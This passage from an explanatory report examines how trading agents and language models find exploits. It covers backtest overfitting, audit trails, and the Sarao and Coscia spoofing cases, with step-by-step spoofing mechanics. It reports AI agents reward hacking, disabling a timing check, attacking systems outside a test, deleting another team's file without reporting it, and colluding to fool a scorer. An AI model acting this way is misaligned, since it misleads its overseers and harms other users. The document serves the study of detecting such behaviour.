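Learning agents already have some role in real markets. According to Dou and colleagues, American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Gong (2026) reports that financial institutions are beginning to deploy AI agents in trading. Research on language-model traders is also growing quickly. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that tested complete trading systems on past data, in simulations or in live trading.

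There appears to be no publicly documented case of learning agents colluding in a live financial market, or of a language-model trader devising a manipulation there by itself. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Collusion through timidity would be particularly hard to see, because an agent that has learned to trade too little looks like any other cautious trader, whereas a spoofer leaves a record of cancelled orders.

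## What an optimizer needs in order to find an exploit

A reward for profit is not enough to produce an exploit. Byrd trained two agents with the same method, simulated market and reward, but only one learned to spoof, because the other could not leave an order waiting in the book.

An optimizer is anything that tries alternatives and keeps the ones that score best. It may be a learning agent or a search through thousands of settings, and a market full of competing firms behaves somewhat like an optimizer. To find an exploit, an optimizer needs an action that can trigger the flaw, a reward that includes the resulting gain, a gain that can be distinguished from noise, and enough trials.

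### An action that reaches the flaw

Whoever discovered that Eurex's frame counter missed incomplete messages was working with individual bytes. An agent that can only buy, sell and cancel could not have found this gap, because it has no way to send an incomplete message.

The agent must also be able to tell when to act. When Dou and colleagues hid the last price from their speculators, collusion through punishment disappeared, even though the speculators could still place all the same orders.

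Access to the flaw seems to matter just as much outside finance. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30 percent of runs. The model could read the entire scoring program in RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, which could explain part of the difference.

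Sometimes the flaw is just that the agent can access the answers. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test using information it was not supposed to have. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might find the fix in a later version of the code.

### A reward that registers the gain

Shearer and Rauterberg's agent had a reason to overpay for shares only because its reward included the contracts tied to the benchmark. If the reward leaves out a gain, the agent cannot learn to pursue it.

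A long delay has almost the same effect. Dou and colleagues' agents multiplied future profits by 0.95 for each period of delay, so €1,000 earned a hundred periods later would count as about €6. An agent that discounts this way would have little reason to spend a hundred periods preparing a manipulation, but it could still learn a spoof that pays within a few periods.

A human trader knows about fines and prison, but these don't influence an agent trained on trading profit unless someone includes a penalty for them in the reward.

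Language models complicate this account because they usually get no reward for what they do after training. METR points out that o3 received no reward for scoring well in METR's tests. The model had presumably learned to cheat in training, where similar behaviour did earn reward, and continued to do so in the tests.

The information about scoring in a prompt can still greatly affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When the prompt added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In a comparison group without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

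### A signal that stands out from the noise

Suppose an exploit earns €1 per attempt on average, but ordinary price movements make each attempt's result vary with a standard deviation of €50. After n attempts, the average result has a standard error of 50/√n euros. For the €1 gain to be twice that size, which is a common minimum for taking a result seriously, the trader needs

n = (2 × 50 / 1)² = 10,000 attempts.

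If the exploit earned only 50 cents, it would take 40,000. This is why higher volatility kept the agents described earlier from finding the profitable round trip.

A firm testing a faster way to send orders can detect an improvement in fewer trials by measuring how often it wins the race instead of how much money it makes. If the technique raised its success rate from 7 to 28 percent, as Mosaic claimed for its own test, about 25 races with the technique and 25 without would usually be enough to notice the difference, even though it might not show up in the profits from those 50 races.

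Software tests give an even clearer signal, since a program either passes or fails. A cheat that turns a failure into a pass is worth repeating after a single success. That may be one reason so much evidence of reward hacking comes from programming.

### Enough trials

An optimizer can't learn from something it never tries. An agent that picked at random among Byrd's six actions would produce any particular sequence of five about once in 6⁵ = 7,776 attempts. Real learners do better when part of the sequence already earns a reward, because they can keep that part and vary the rest, but if no part does, they may never find the full sequence. The small model that Tran and Yu trained to set prices almost never started a price war, so it had hardly any chance to learn that one would work.

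Further training that includes reinforcement learning seems to produce more exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of openly available language models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first this kind of training. In one of the eight test situations, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty, and a program checked only the format of the answers. A model gamed the specification if it invented a summary for the empty file.

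In each of the four pairs, the second model exploited its instructions 32 to 170 percent more often than the first. The average increase was 301 percent in the programming tasks and 43 percent in the others. Most of these models were trained on mathematics and programming, which fits the idea that they learned the behaviour during that training. But some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

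Understanding how a system works can replace trial and error. Eisenberg worked out from how Mango valued accounts that it would lend against an inflated token, so he didn't need thousands of attempts to discover it. Language models fall between trial and error and this kind of reasoning, since they can use an idea they have read about. When Vaid showed code that got past the faulty test to agents working alone, without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

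### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Trying more strategies makes an optimizer more likely to find a real exploit, but also more likely to find a false one. Among many strategies with no merit, some will do well by luck, and an optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring strategy will keep one of those.

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1. Investors commonly estimate the ratio with a backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have done on past prices.

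Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the luckiest strategy is likely to look. One of their examples is the popular rule of holding a share whenever its average price over the last m days is above its average over the last n days, where m is smaller than n. If m and n can go up to 46, the rule already has 1,035 versions.

Suppose N strategies are all worthless and their results are independent and normally distributed. The expected best result, in standard errors, is approximately

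(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

Here γ is about 0.5772, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 1,000 this gives

0.4228 × 3.090 + 0.5772 × 3.376 = 3.26.

The annualized Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1 with one year of data, and about 1/√y with y years. The best of a thousand such strategies tested on one year of data will therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 on average, even though its true value is zero.

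| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | With five years | Years needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The 1,035 versions of the moving-average rule amount to far fewer independent attempts, because a rule using 10 and 30 days makes nearly the same trades as one using 10 and 31. They would therefore do less damage than the table suggests.

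This can happen without anyone cheating. If a researcher accurately reports the best of a thousand backtests but doesn't mention the other 999, investors can't tell how impressive the result is. Testing the winner on data set aside in advance helps, but Bailey and colleagues warn that this check also doesn't account for the number of attempts. If the researcher tries another strategy whenever one fails the check, the reserved data become part of the search.

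### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction. Instead of asking whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio is above zero, it asks whether the ratio is above what luck would be expected to produce in a search of that size. The formula is

DSR = Z( (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²) ).

S is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, before annualizing, and T is the number of periods. Z(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. S₀, the hurdle, is the expected best result from the previous formula multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the return distribution. A strategy that makes small, steady profits with an occasional enormous loss has negative skew and high kurtosis, both of which lower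 its score.

Suppose a firm tries 1,000 strategies on a year of 250 trading days, and the best has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 3.5, or 3.5/√250 = 0.221 per day. If the ratios vary across strategies as much as luck alone would make them, the daily hurdle is 3.26/√250, or 0.206. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.60. Without the hurdle it would be 0.9997, which looks like near certainty.

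Researchers often want a score of at least 0.95, and the strategy would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.9 to reach it. The lower score is fair, since the best of a thousand worthless strategies would have a ratio of 3.5 or higher about one time in five.

The correction requires an accurate count of the strategies tried. This is hard to get from a team that has tried things for years and deleted the failures, and harder to get for a learning agent. An agent that adjusts its policy a million times has tried more than one strategy but fewer than a million independent ones, and no simple rule gives the right number.

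A more convincing test uses data that did not exist when the researcher chose the strategy. Bailey and colleagues praise David Leinweber and his co-author Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. But an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so even an excellent strategy could easily show poor results.

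The table also shows that going from a thousand attempts to a million raises the expected best ratio only from 3.26 to 4.87. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 20, and a fault in the simulation is more likely. The deflated Sharpe ratio does not protect against such a fault, because a strategy that exploits it makes its imaginary profits very reliably.

### Exploits that exist only in the simulator

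A common fault is to assume that a waiting order trades whenever the market reaches its price. For example, a share has a bid of €10.00 and a mid price of €10.01, and the mid price is equally likely to rise or fall by two cents. An agent places an order to buy at €10.00. If the order always trades, the agent gains three cents when the price rises and loses one cent when it falls, so it makes an average of one cent per order.

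On a real exchange, other buyers are ahead of the agent in the queue. In the worst case, its order trades only when enough people sell to use up the whole queue and push the price down. The agent then loses one cent every time it buys, and it misses every price rise. An optimizer trained in the faulty simulator would learn to place as many of these orders as possible.

Another fault is to let the agent trade without moving the price. A simulator that replays old orders may let it buy a million shares at €10.02 when only 400 were for sale, which rewards recklessly large trades. The agent also cannot learn manipulation that depends on other traders' reactions. Spoofing, for example, earns nothing in a pure replay because the recorded traders cannot react to a false order.

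Simulators can also leak information from the future. A flawed backtest might let the agent use a day's closing price to decide what to buy that morning. Or it might have survivorship bias, meaning it includes only companies that still exist, so the agent never buys one that later went bankrupt.

This problem is much harder to remove with language models. Suppose a model's training text runs to 2025 and somebody tests it on bank shares from early 2023. The text may include reports of which American banks failed that March, so the model could avoid them without any skill at forecasting. Splitting the price data by date doesn't help if the training text covers the test period.

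Testing the model only on prices from after its training text ends would avoid this problem, but it can leave too little data. If the text ended three months ago, a worthless strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio, estimated from those three months, has a standard error of 2. The developer will probably have replaced the model by the time enough data have accumulated.

Readers can't check many published tests for these faults. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, 50 had reports explaining how the researchers kept training and test periods in the right order. Reports on 48 described how they dealt with survivorship bias, 47 covered trading costs, and 47 explained how simulated orders were executed. Some of the other researchers may have handled these things properly without saying so, but the profits they reported are hard to interpret.

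The same difficulty affects tests of AI models in general. In one of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a program that ran fast on a graphics chip. Its code looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the function the system used to measure time, which made the program appear almost infinitely fast, though only in that test.

METR (2026) later measured how much such tricks can distort a result. It tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a huge margin of error, when it left them out. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

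### How often agents cheat outside finance

Trained agents exploit their tasks often enough that several organisations now measure it regularly. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute gave models hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden code inside a simulated computer network while following rules about what they could attack. Another AI model reviewed the records for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task.

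All the models tried to cheat in at least some runs. They looked for solutions on the internet, attacked computers outside the exercise and probed the testing software for answers. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

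A configuration error made one exercise impossible. The model kept working on it anyway, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that tests 20 models on more ordinary work. The benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

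The share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios, ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent. The plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between the best models mean little, but the difference between 1 percent and 50 percent is too large to be due to chance.

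All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so differences in opportunity can't explain this range. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate cheat successfully. An optimizer needs the four conditions to discover an exploit, but a trained model may not use one even when it could.

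Training on exploitable rewards can also make models more likely to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code or resisting oversight. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites 2025 research that found this effect, including a November study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

Low measured rates of cheating are good news only if the tests catch most of it. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The same concern applies to Byrd's spoofing detector.

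### Are trading firms like learned agents?

The people behind most real market exploits understood exactly what they were doing. Staff at the trading firm Athena, for example, called it "owning the game". In contrast, the learned agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of the race it was supposed to be in. This difference limits the analogy between trading firms that exploit an exchange's rules and agents that learn to game a badly written reward.

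This contrast is less sharp for recent language models. After o3 produced one of its plans to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. In AISI's tests, however, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

In these cases the exchange's objective fails, so the comparison with the boat holds if the exchange is treated as the designer. This answers another objection, that profit was the firms' true goal and so their owners, unlike the boat's designers, got what they wanted. However, the exchange doesn't train or own the firms, so it can't simply correct their reward and start again.

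Defenders of the comparison can also reply that what anyone intends or understands hardly matters, because competition selects and spreads profitable conduct anyway. A firm that finds a profitable technique by chance can grow, and its rivals can copy the technique without knowing why it works. Rivals that don't copy it may have to leave the market.

The reply is most convincing for firms that would rather not take part. In the model by Budish and colleagues, a firm that doesn't buy faster equipment loses every race. Mosaic said its rivals' use of incomplete frames had nearly made it insolvent. If so, even a firm that considered the practice improper was under heavy pressure to adopt it.

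But selection through growth alone would be slow. If firms using an exploit own 1 percent of the capital in a market, and their capital grows by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent, they would take about 34 years to own half of the capital. Most exploits last far less time than that, so they must spread mainly by imitation, as people hear about them, change jobs or work out what a rival is doing.

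AI agents can be quick to imitate each other. In Vaid's team experiments, 94 percent of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round afterwards to 30 percent three rounds later. Faisal reports that outside the laboratory, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to fool a benchmark's scoring program.

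This is good evidence that exploits can spread, but weaker evidence that they spread because they are profitable. Vaid's agents also copied cheats that had failed. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 out of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

Unlike Vaid's agents, trading firms also have a reason to keep their exploits secret. A coding cheat works just as well after others copy it, but a stale quote can be taken only once, so every firm that learns the trick leaves less for the rest.

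Competition also spreads some trading strategies that succeeded only by luck, because people mistake the luck for a sound method. Among a thousand funds with no skill, the best first-year Sharpe ratio would still be about 3.3 on average, and the fund that achieved it would attract money and imitators.

The reply doesn't explain how firms discover exploits. Only around ten firms compete for the fastest reactions at Eurex, far too few for random variation among them to turn up the trick of sending eight bytes with no frame behind them. Somebody had to understand how the switches worked. A learning agent, by contrast, can make up for a lack of understanding with millions of attempts in a simulator.

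People also hold back in ways that a pure optimizer wouldn't. METR paid people to attempt the same tasks as the models it tested, and offered them more money for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did. Akkermans says his former colleagues at Optiver also left a trick unused because they thought it broke the rules.

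## How the conduct was detected and who was held responsible

Traders with fewer scruples than Akkermans's colleagues may hold back only if they expect to get caught. For many offences, the authorities must also prove the trader's intent.

The public record of trades reveals little about spoofing. In the earlier example, it would show a sale of 200 shares at €10.02 and a purchase of 200 at €10.00. It would not show the large false orders, because they never traded. Those orders appeared briefly in the order book, but without their owner's name. To find the spoofer, a regulator needs a record of every order, change and cancellation, with accurate times and an identifier for each trader.

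### Audit trails

A record like this is called an audit trail. For decades, American regulators had to send brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets". An electronic version is still in use, but according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal a spoofer's cancelled orders. Some markets had their own audit trails from the 1990s on, but combining them was slow and prone to error.

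The Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012, covers orders for shares and options across the whole American market. If a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, the broker and both exchanges report what they received, passed on, changed, cancelled or traded. Each report carries an identifier that links it to the previous step, so the system can join the reports into the history of a single order.

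The system also gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow the same customer across several brokers. This would help expose schemes like the rebate trades described earlier.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025 and then $156 million for 2026. The system recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times as many as planned. Critics have also objected on privacy grounds, and since January 2026 the system no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses. A regulator can still see that one customer placed 10,000 suspicious orders, but has to ask the broker who that customer is.

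The SEC's concept release, published in April 2026, invited comments on almost every part of the system. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* points out that one question was whether to replace it with a different audit trail. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further.

In November the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data, but Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

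The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two compliant firms' clocks could still differ by 100 milliseconds, so their combined records might show a cancellation before the trade that prompted it. Firms' clocks are far too coarse to show who was first in a race like those in London, so investigators would still need the exchange's timestamps for that.

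The audit trail leaves out futures, even though the May 2010 crash that prompted it centred on a futures contract. To trace futures trades, investigators rely on the futures exchanges' own records. According to the broker Themis Trading, every order on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) carries a code, Tag 50, that identifies the trader who entered it.

### What surveillance looks for

The simplest measure to compute from these records is the share of orders a trader cancels. A high share proves little by itself, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. Michael Coscia, whose case comes later in this section, put this share at 98 percent for high-frequency traders.

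Comparing a trader's large orders with its small ones is more useful than looking at its cancellation rate. An honest market maker might place 1,000 orders for 10 shares each and cancel 980 of them. Its average order and average trade are both 10 shares, a ratio of 100 percent. A spoofer with the same cancellation rate might place 500 orders for 5 shares and 500 for 50, with only small orders trading. Its average order is 27.5 shares and its average trade is 5, a ratio of 550 percent.

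Investigators can also calculate the order-book imbalance just before each trade, with and without the trader's own orders. In the earlier example, the imbalance was 0.71 when the spoofer's 200 shares sold, but would have been zero without the order for 3,000. Investigators have reason to suspect a trader who repeatedly sells while their own buy orders raise the imbalance, then immediately cancels those orders.

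Honest trading can produce the same sequence of orders as spoofing. Suppose a market maker owes 1,000 shares and wants to buy them back. It bids for 1,000 at €10.00 while offering only 100 at €10.02. Someone buys the 100. The market maker takes this as a sign that the price is rising, so it cancels its bid and posts a new one at €10.01. The record contains a large buy order, a small sale, and the cancellation of the large order, just as it would for a spoofer. Unlike a spoofer, the market maker wanted the 1,000 shares, and over many repetitions some of its large bids will trade.

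Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms because there is so much honest trading. Byrd's spoofing detector wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 sequences of 20 messages. At the same error rate, it would raise over two million false alarms a day on the events in the Consolidated Audit Trail, divided into sequences of 20. Investigators can use surveillance to decide where to look, but they still have to establish what the trader was doing.

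### The trader the official report missed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes, an episode now called the flash crash. The Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points at its lowest. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and rose back to $39.51 in four minutes.

That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report attributing the crash to an already volatile market and a very large sale of E-minis, the Chicago futures on the S&P 500. The seller, later identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts. The report did not name Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London and was his company's only employee.

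Sarao had been using a modified version of ordinary trading software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), whose findings he admitted, the program placed four to six very large sell orders, the lowest usually three or four price steps above the best offer. When the price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, on average within half a second, so they were visible to everybody but rarely close enough to trade. Of 19,888 such orders, only 90 traded even in part. While these false orders were in the book, Sarao's genuine orders earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract as they did at other times.

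A second program exploited the CME's queue rules, under which an order goes to the back if its owner increases its size. Whenever other traders joined the queue behind one of Sarao's false orders, the program added one contract to that order, which sent it to the back again. Eurex's fastest firms, by contrast, spend heavily to be first in the queue.

On the day of the flash crash, Sarao changed orders totalling more than 20 million contracts, while all other traders together changed fewer than 19 million, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015). These totals presumably count an order's full size each time it changed. Adding up the changes by trader would have shown that he had the highest total.

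Regulators may have missed Sarao because they weren't looking at the right data, according to Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist who co-wrote the 2010 report (Gulf Times). *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that most academic studies had also looked only at completed trades.

The case began with an anonymous outsider who spent hundreds of hours analysing data before going to the CFTC, according to Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he used the layering program on more than 400 trading days and that his profit from E-minis totalled over $40 million. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. To settle the civil case, he also admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day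 of the crash, according to the CFTC (2016).

### How much Sarao contributed to the crash

Part of the evidence that Sarao contributed to the crash is the size of his orders. From 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time, his layered orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders in the visible book. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* reports that Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who analysed the data for the CFTC, concluded that these orders added to the imbalance that regulators had blamed for causing buyers to withdraw.

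Aldrich and colleagues examined the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book, millisecond by millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the best offer. They then tested whether order imbalances that far from the best prices predicted price changes on various days, and found little or no relationship. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and that Waddell & Reed's sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it.

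Figures in the complaint also suggest that Sarao's orders accounted for only part of the imbalance between sell and buy orders. When he cancelled his layered orders, they were nearly as large as all the buy orders in the book combined. If they also made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell orders, the ratio of sell to buy orders was between 3.4 and 5 to 1. Without his orders, it would still have been between 2.4 and 4 to 1, unless they had drawn in other sellers.

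The timing also counts in Sarao's favor. He cancelled the layered orders shortly after 1:40, and the steepest fall began about two minutes later. Waddell & Reed's program, which had started at 1:32, was selling about 20 times as many contracts as Sarao's layered orders contained at their largest, and it actually sold them. But Sarao kept placing other false orders until 1:45, and buyers he had scared off earlier may not have returned in time.

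His profit that day was about $879,000. Two days earlier, with no crash, he had made about $877,000.

Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some programs tracked the deeper part of the order book and stopped buying because of Sarao's orders. They had no access to those programs, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders. Sarao's admission doesn't settle the matter, because he knew whether he had meant his orders to be filled but was in no better position than anyone else to know what had caused the crash.

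### Michael Coscia's decoys

Sarao's guilt did not depend on any of this, because American prosecutors don't have to show that a spoofer moved prices. They must prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders, and the leading case on proving that intent is the prosecution of Michael Coscia, a futures trader.

In 2011 Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to build two trading programs. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal court's opinion, describes one cycle of trading in copper futures. The prices are in the exchange's units, where the smallest step is 5:

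1. Coscia's program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Other traders saw demand rising, and someone bought the five contracts at 32755.
3. It cancelled the large orders and bid for five contracts at 32750.
4. It placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. Other traders saw supply growing, and someone sold it five contracts at 32750.
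5. It cancelled the sell orders.

The whole cycle took about two-thirds of a second and gained one price step on five contracts. The program repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million in about ten weeks, or roughly $28,000 per trading day. A Citadel trader testified that his firm lost $480 to Coscia in 400 milliseconds.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2017.

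### How the program's design proved intent

Coscia argued that his orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them while they were in the order book, and traders did so thousands of times. He also argued that the law gave prosecutors no way to distinguish him from other traders who cancel nearly all their orders.

The appeal court's ruling depended on when Coscia decided to cancel his large orders. A market maker who posts an offer and withdraws it after bad news was willing to trade until the news came. Coscia's program cancelled each large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or sooner if any part of it traded or the small order on the other side traded in full. These rules covered almost every possible outcome, so the court concluded that he had meant to cancel the large orders from the start.

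The rule about partial trades is especially revealing, because someone who wants to buy 50 contracts is normally pleased to get the first five. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only his large orders had this protection, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

Park told the jury that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to "pump" the market. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple singled out this testimony at the appeal hearing as critical to showing intent.

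The trading records agreed with Park:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that traded on the CME | 0.08% of his large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Orders that traded on Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of his large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders in the book for over a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size relative to average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

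The court said that no single piece of evidence of this kind necessarily proves spoofing, but that a jury could easily infer intent from all of it together. The records were strong evidence because they showed that Coscia cancelled his large orders more often than his small ones. A general habit of cancelling would have affected both.

Sarao's emails to his programmers, like Park's testimony, were evidence of intent. In 2009 he asked one programmer for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because other traders would otherwise notice what he was doing, "rendering my spoofing pointless".

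In both cases, the trader had to explain the deception to a programmer to automate it, and the explanation became evidence. Park, one of the programmers, was a witness, but prosecutors charged another, Jitesh Thakkar, whose firm had written software for Sarao. Thakkar's trial in 2019 ended without a jury verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case.

### American and European tests

Prosecutors can also use other offences in American law against a spoofer, and these require different states of mind. CFTC guidance from 2013 says that recklessness is not enough for spoofing itself. Regulation 180.1, a separate CFTC rule against manipulative schemes, covers both reckless and intentional conduct. Sarao's consent order cites that rule too.

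Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders that hold a price at an abnormal or artificial level. It expressly includes cancellations and algorithmic trading. A trader can escape liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with a market practice that the regulator has accepted. The general prohibition doesn't mention intent, so a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. A separate directive requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime, at least when it is intentional.

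The European test is easier to meet, but it is hard to apply without considering intent. An order to buy 3,000 shares has the same effect on the order book whether or not the trader wants the shares. If the trader does want them, the signal is true, so a regulator who calls it false needs some evidence that the order was not a sincere offer. The obvious evidence is the kind used to convict Coscia. Norway's Supreme Court applied similar wording to the European test when it acquitted Larsen and Veiby, whose purchases had all been real.

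### A learned policy that spoofs unasked

Suppose a firm trains an agent like Byrd's, rewards it only for profit and runs it on a real exchange, where it begins to place large orders, trade on the other side and then cancel those orders. The Coscia, Sarao and Athena cases give little guidance about who would be responsible, because Coscia, Sarao and Athena's staff all knew what their programs were for.

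| Evidence against Coscia | What investigators would find at this firm |
|---|---|
| He asked for a decoy | The engineers asked for profit |
| The code cancelled large orders in almost all circumstances | Nobody wrote a cancellation rule, and the policy consists of learned numbers |
| The programmer explained the purpose | The engineers can explain the reward, the training and the tests |
| Large orders almost never traded | The same pattern, in the same records |

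Only the evidence in the last row, the pattern of trading, is as strong as before. It would probably not be enough under the American spoofing law, because a pattern of trading is circumstantial evidence of intent, and here there may be no intent. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* cites a 2021 article by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl on how autonomous traders challenge rules designed around human intent and accountability.

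Prosecutors would look for a person who found out what the agent was doing. If a compliance officer saw that 35 percent of the agent's small orders traded and almost none of its large ones, and the firm left the agent running, a jury could infer that the firm had adopted the strategy. Under the Singapore court's test in *Quoine*, what people learn while their program is running also counts. A firm whose staff honestly never noticed the pattern would have a good defence against a spoofing charge.

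In Europe, the regulator could argue that the orders gave false signals, whatever the engineers intended. The firm would struggle to give a legitimate reason for orders that its own staff couldn't explain.

Investigators can test a learned policy in a way they could not test Coscia. They can't replay 2011 to see whether he would ever have let a large order trade. But if the firm has saved the policy, they can run it in a simulated market, fill part of a large order early and check whether it cancels the rest. If it does so every time, the policy is avoiding trades on its large orders. If it keeps the order and holds the shares, the large orders look more like sincere offers. Tran and Yu tested their agents for punishment in a similar way.

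Such a test could show what the orders were for without anyone having to decide whether software can have intent. But it would not show that anyone at the firm had a guilty mind.

### Liability for effects, recklessness and a duty to test

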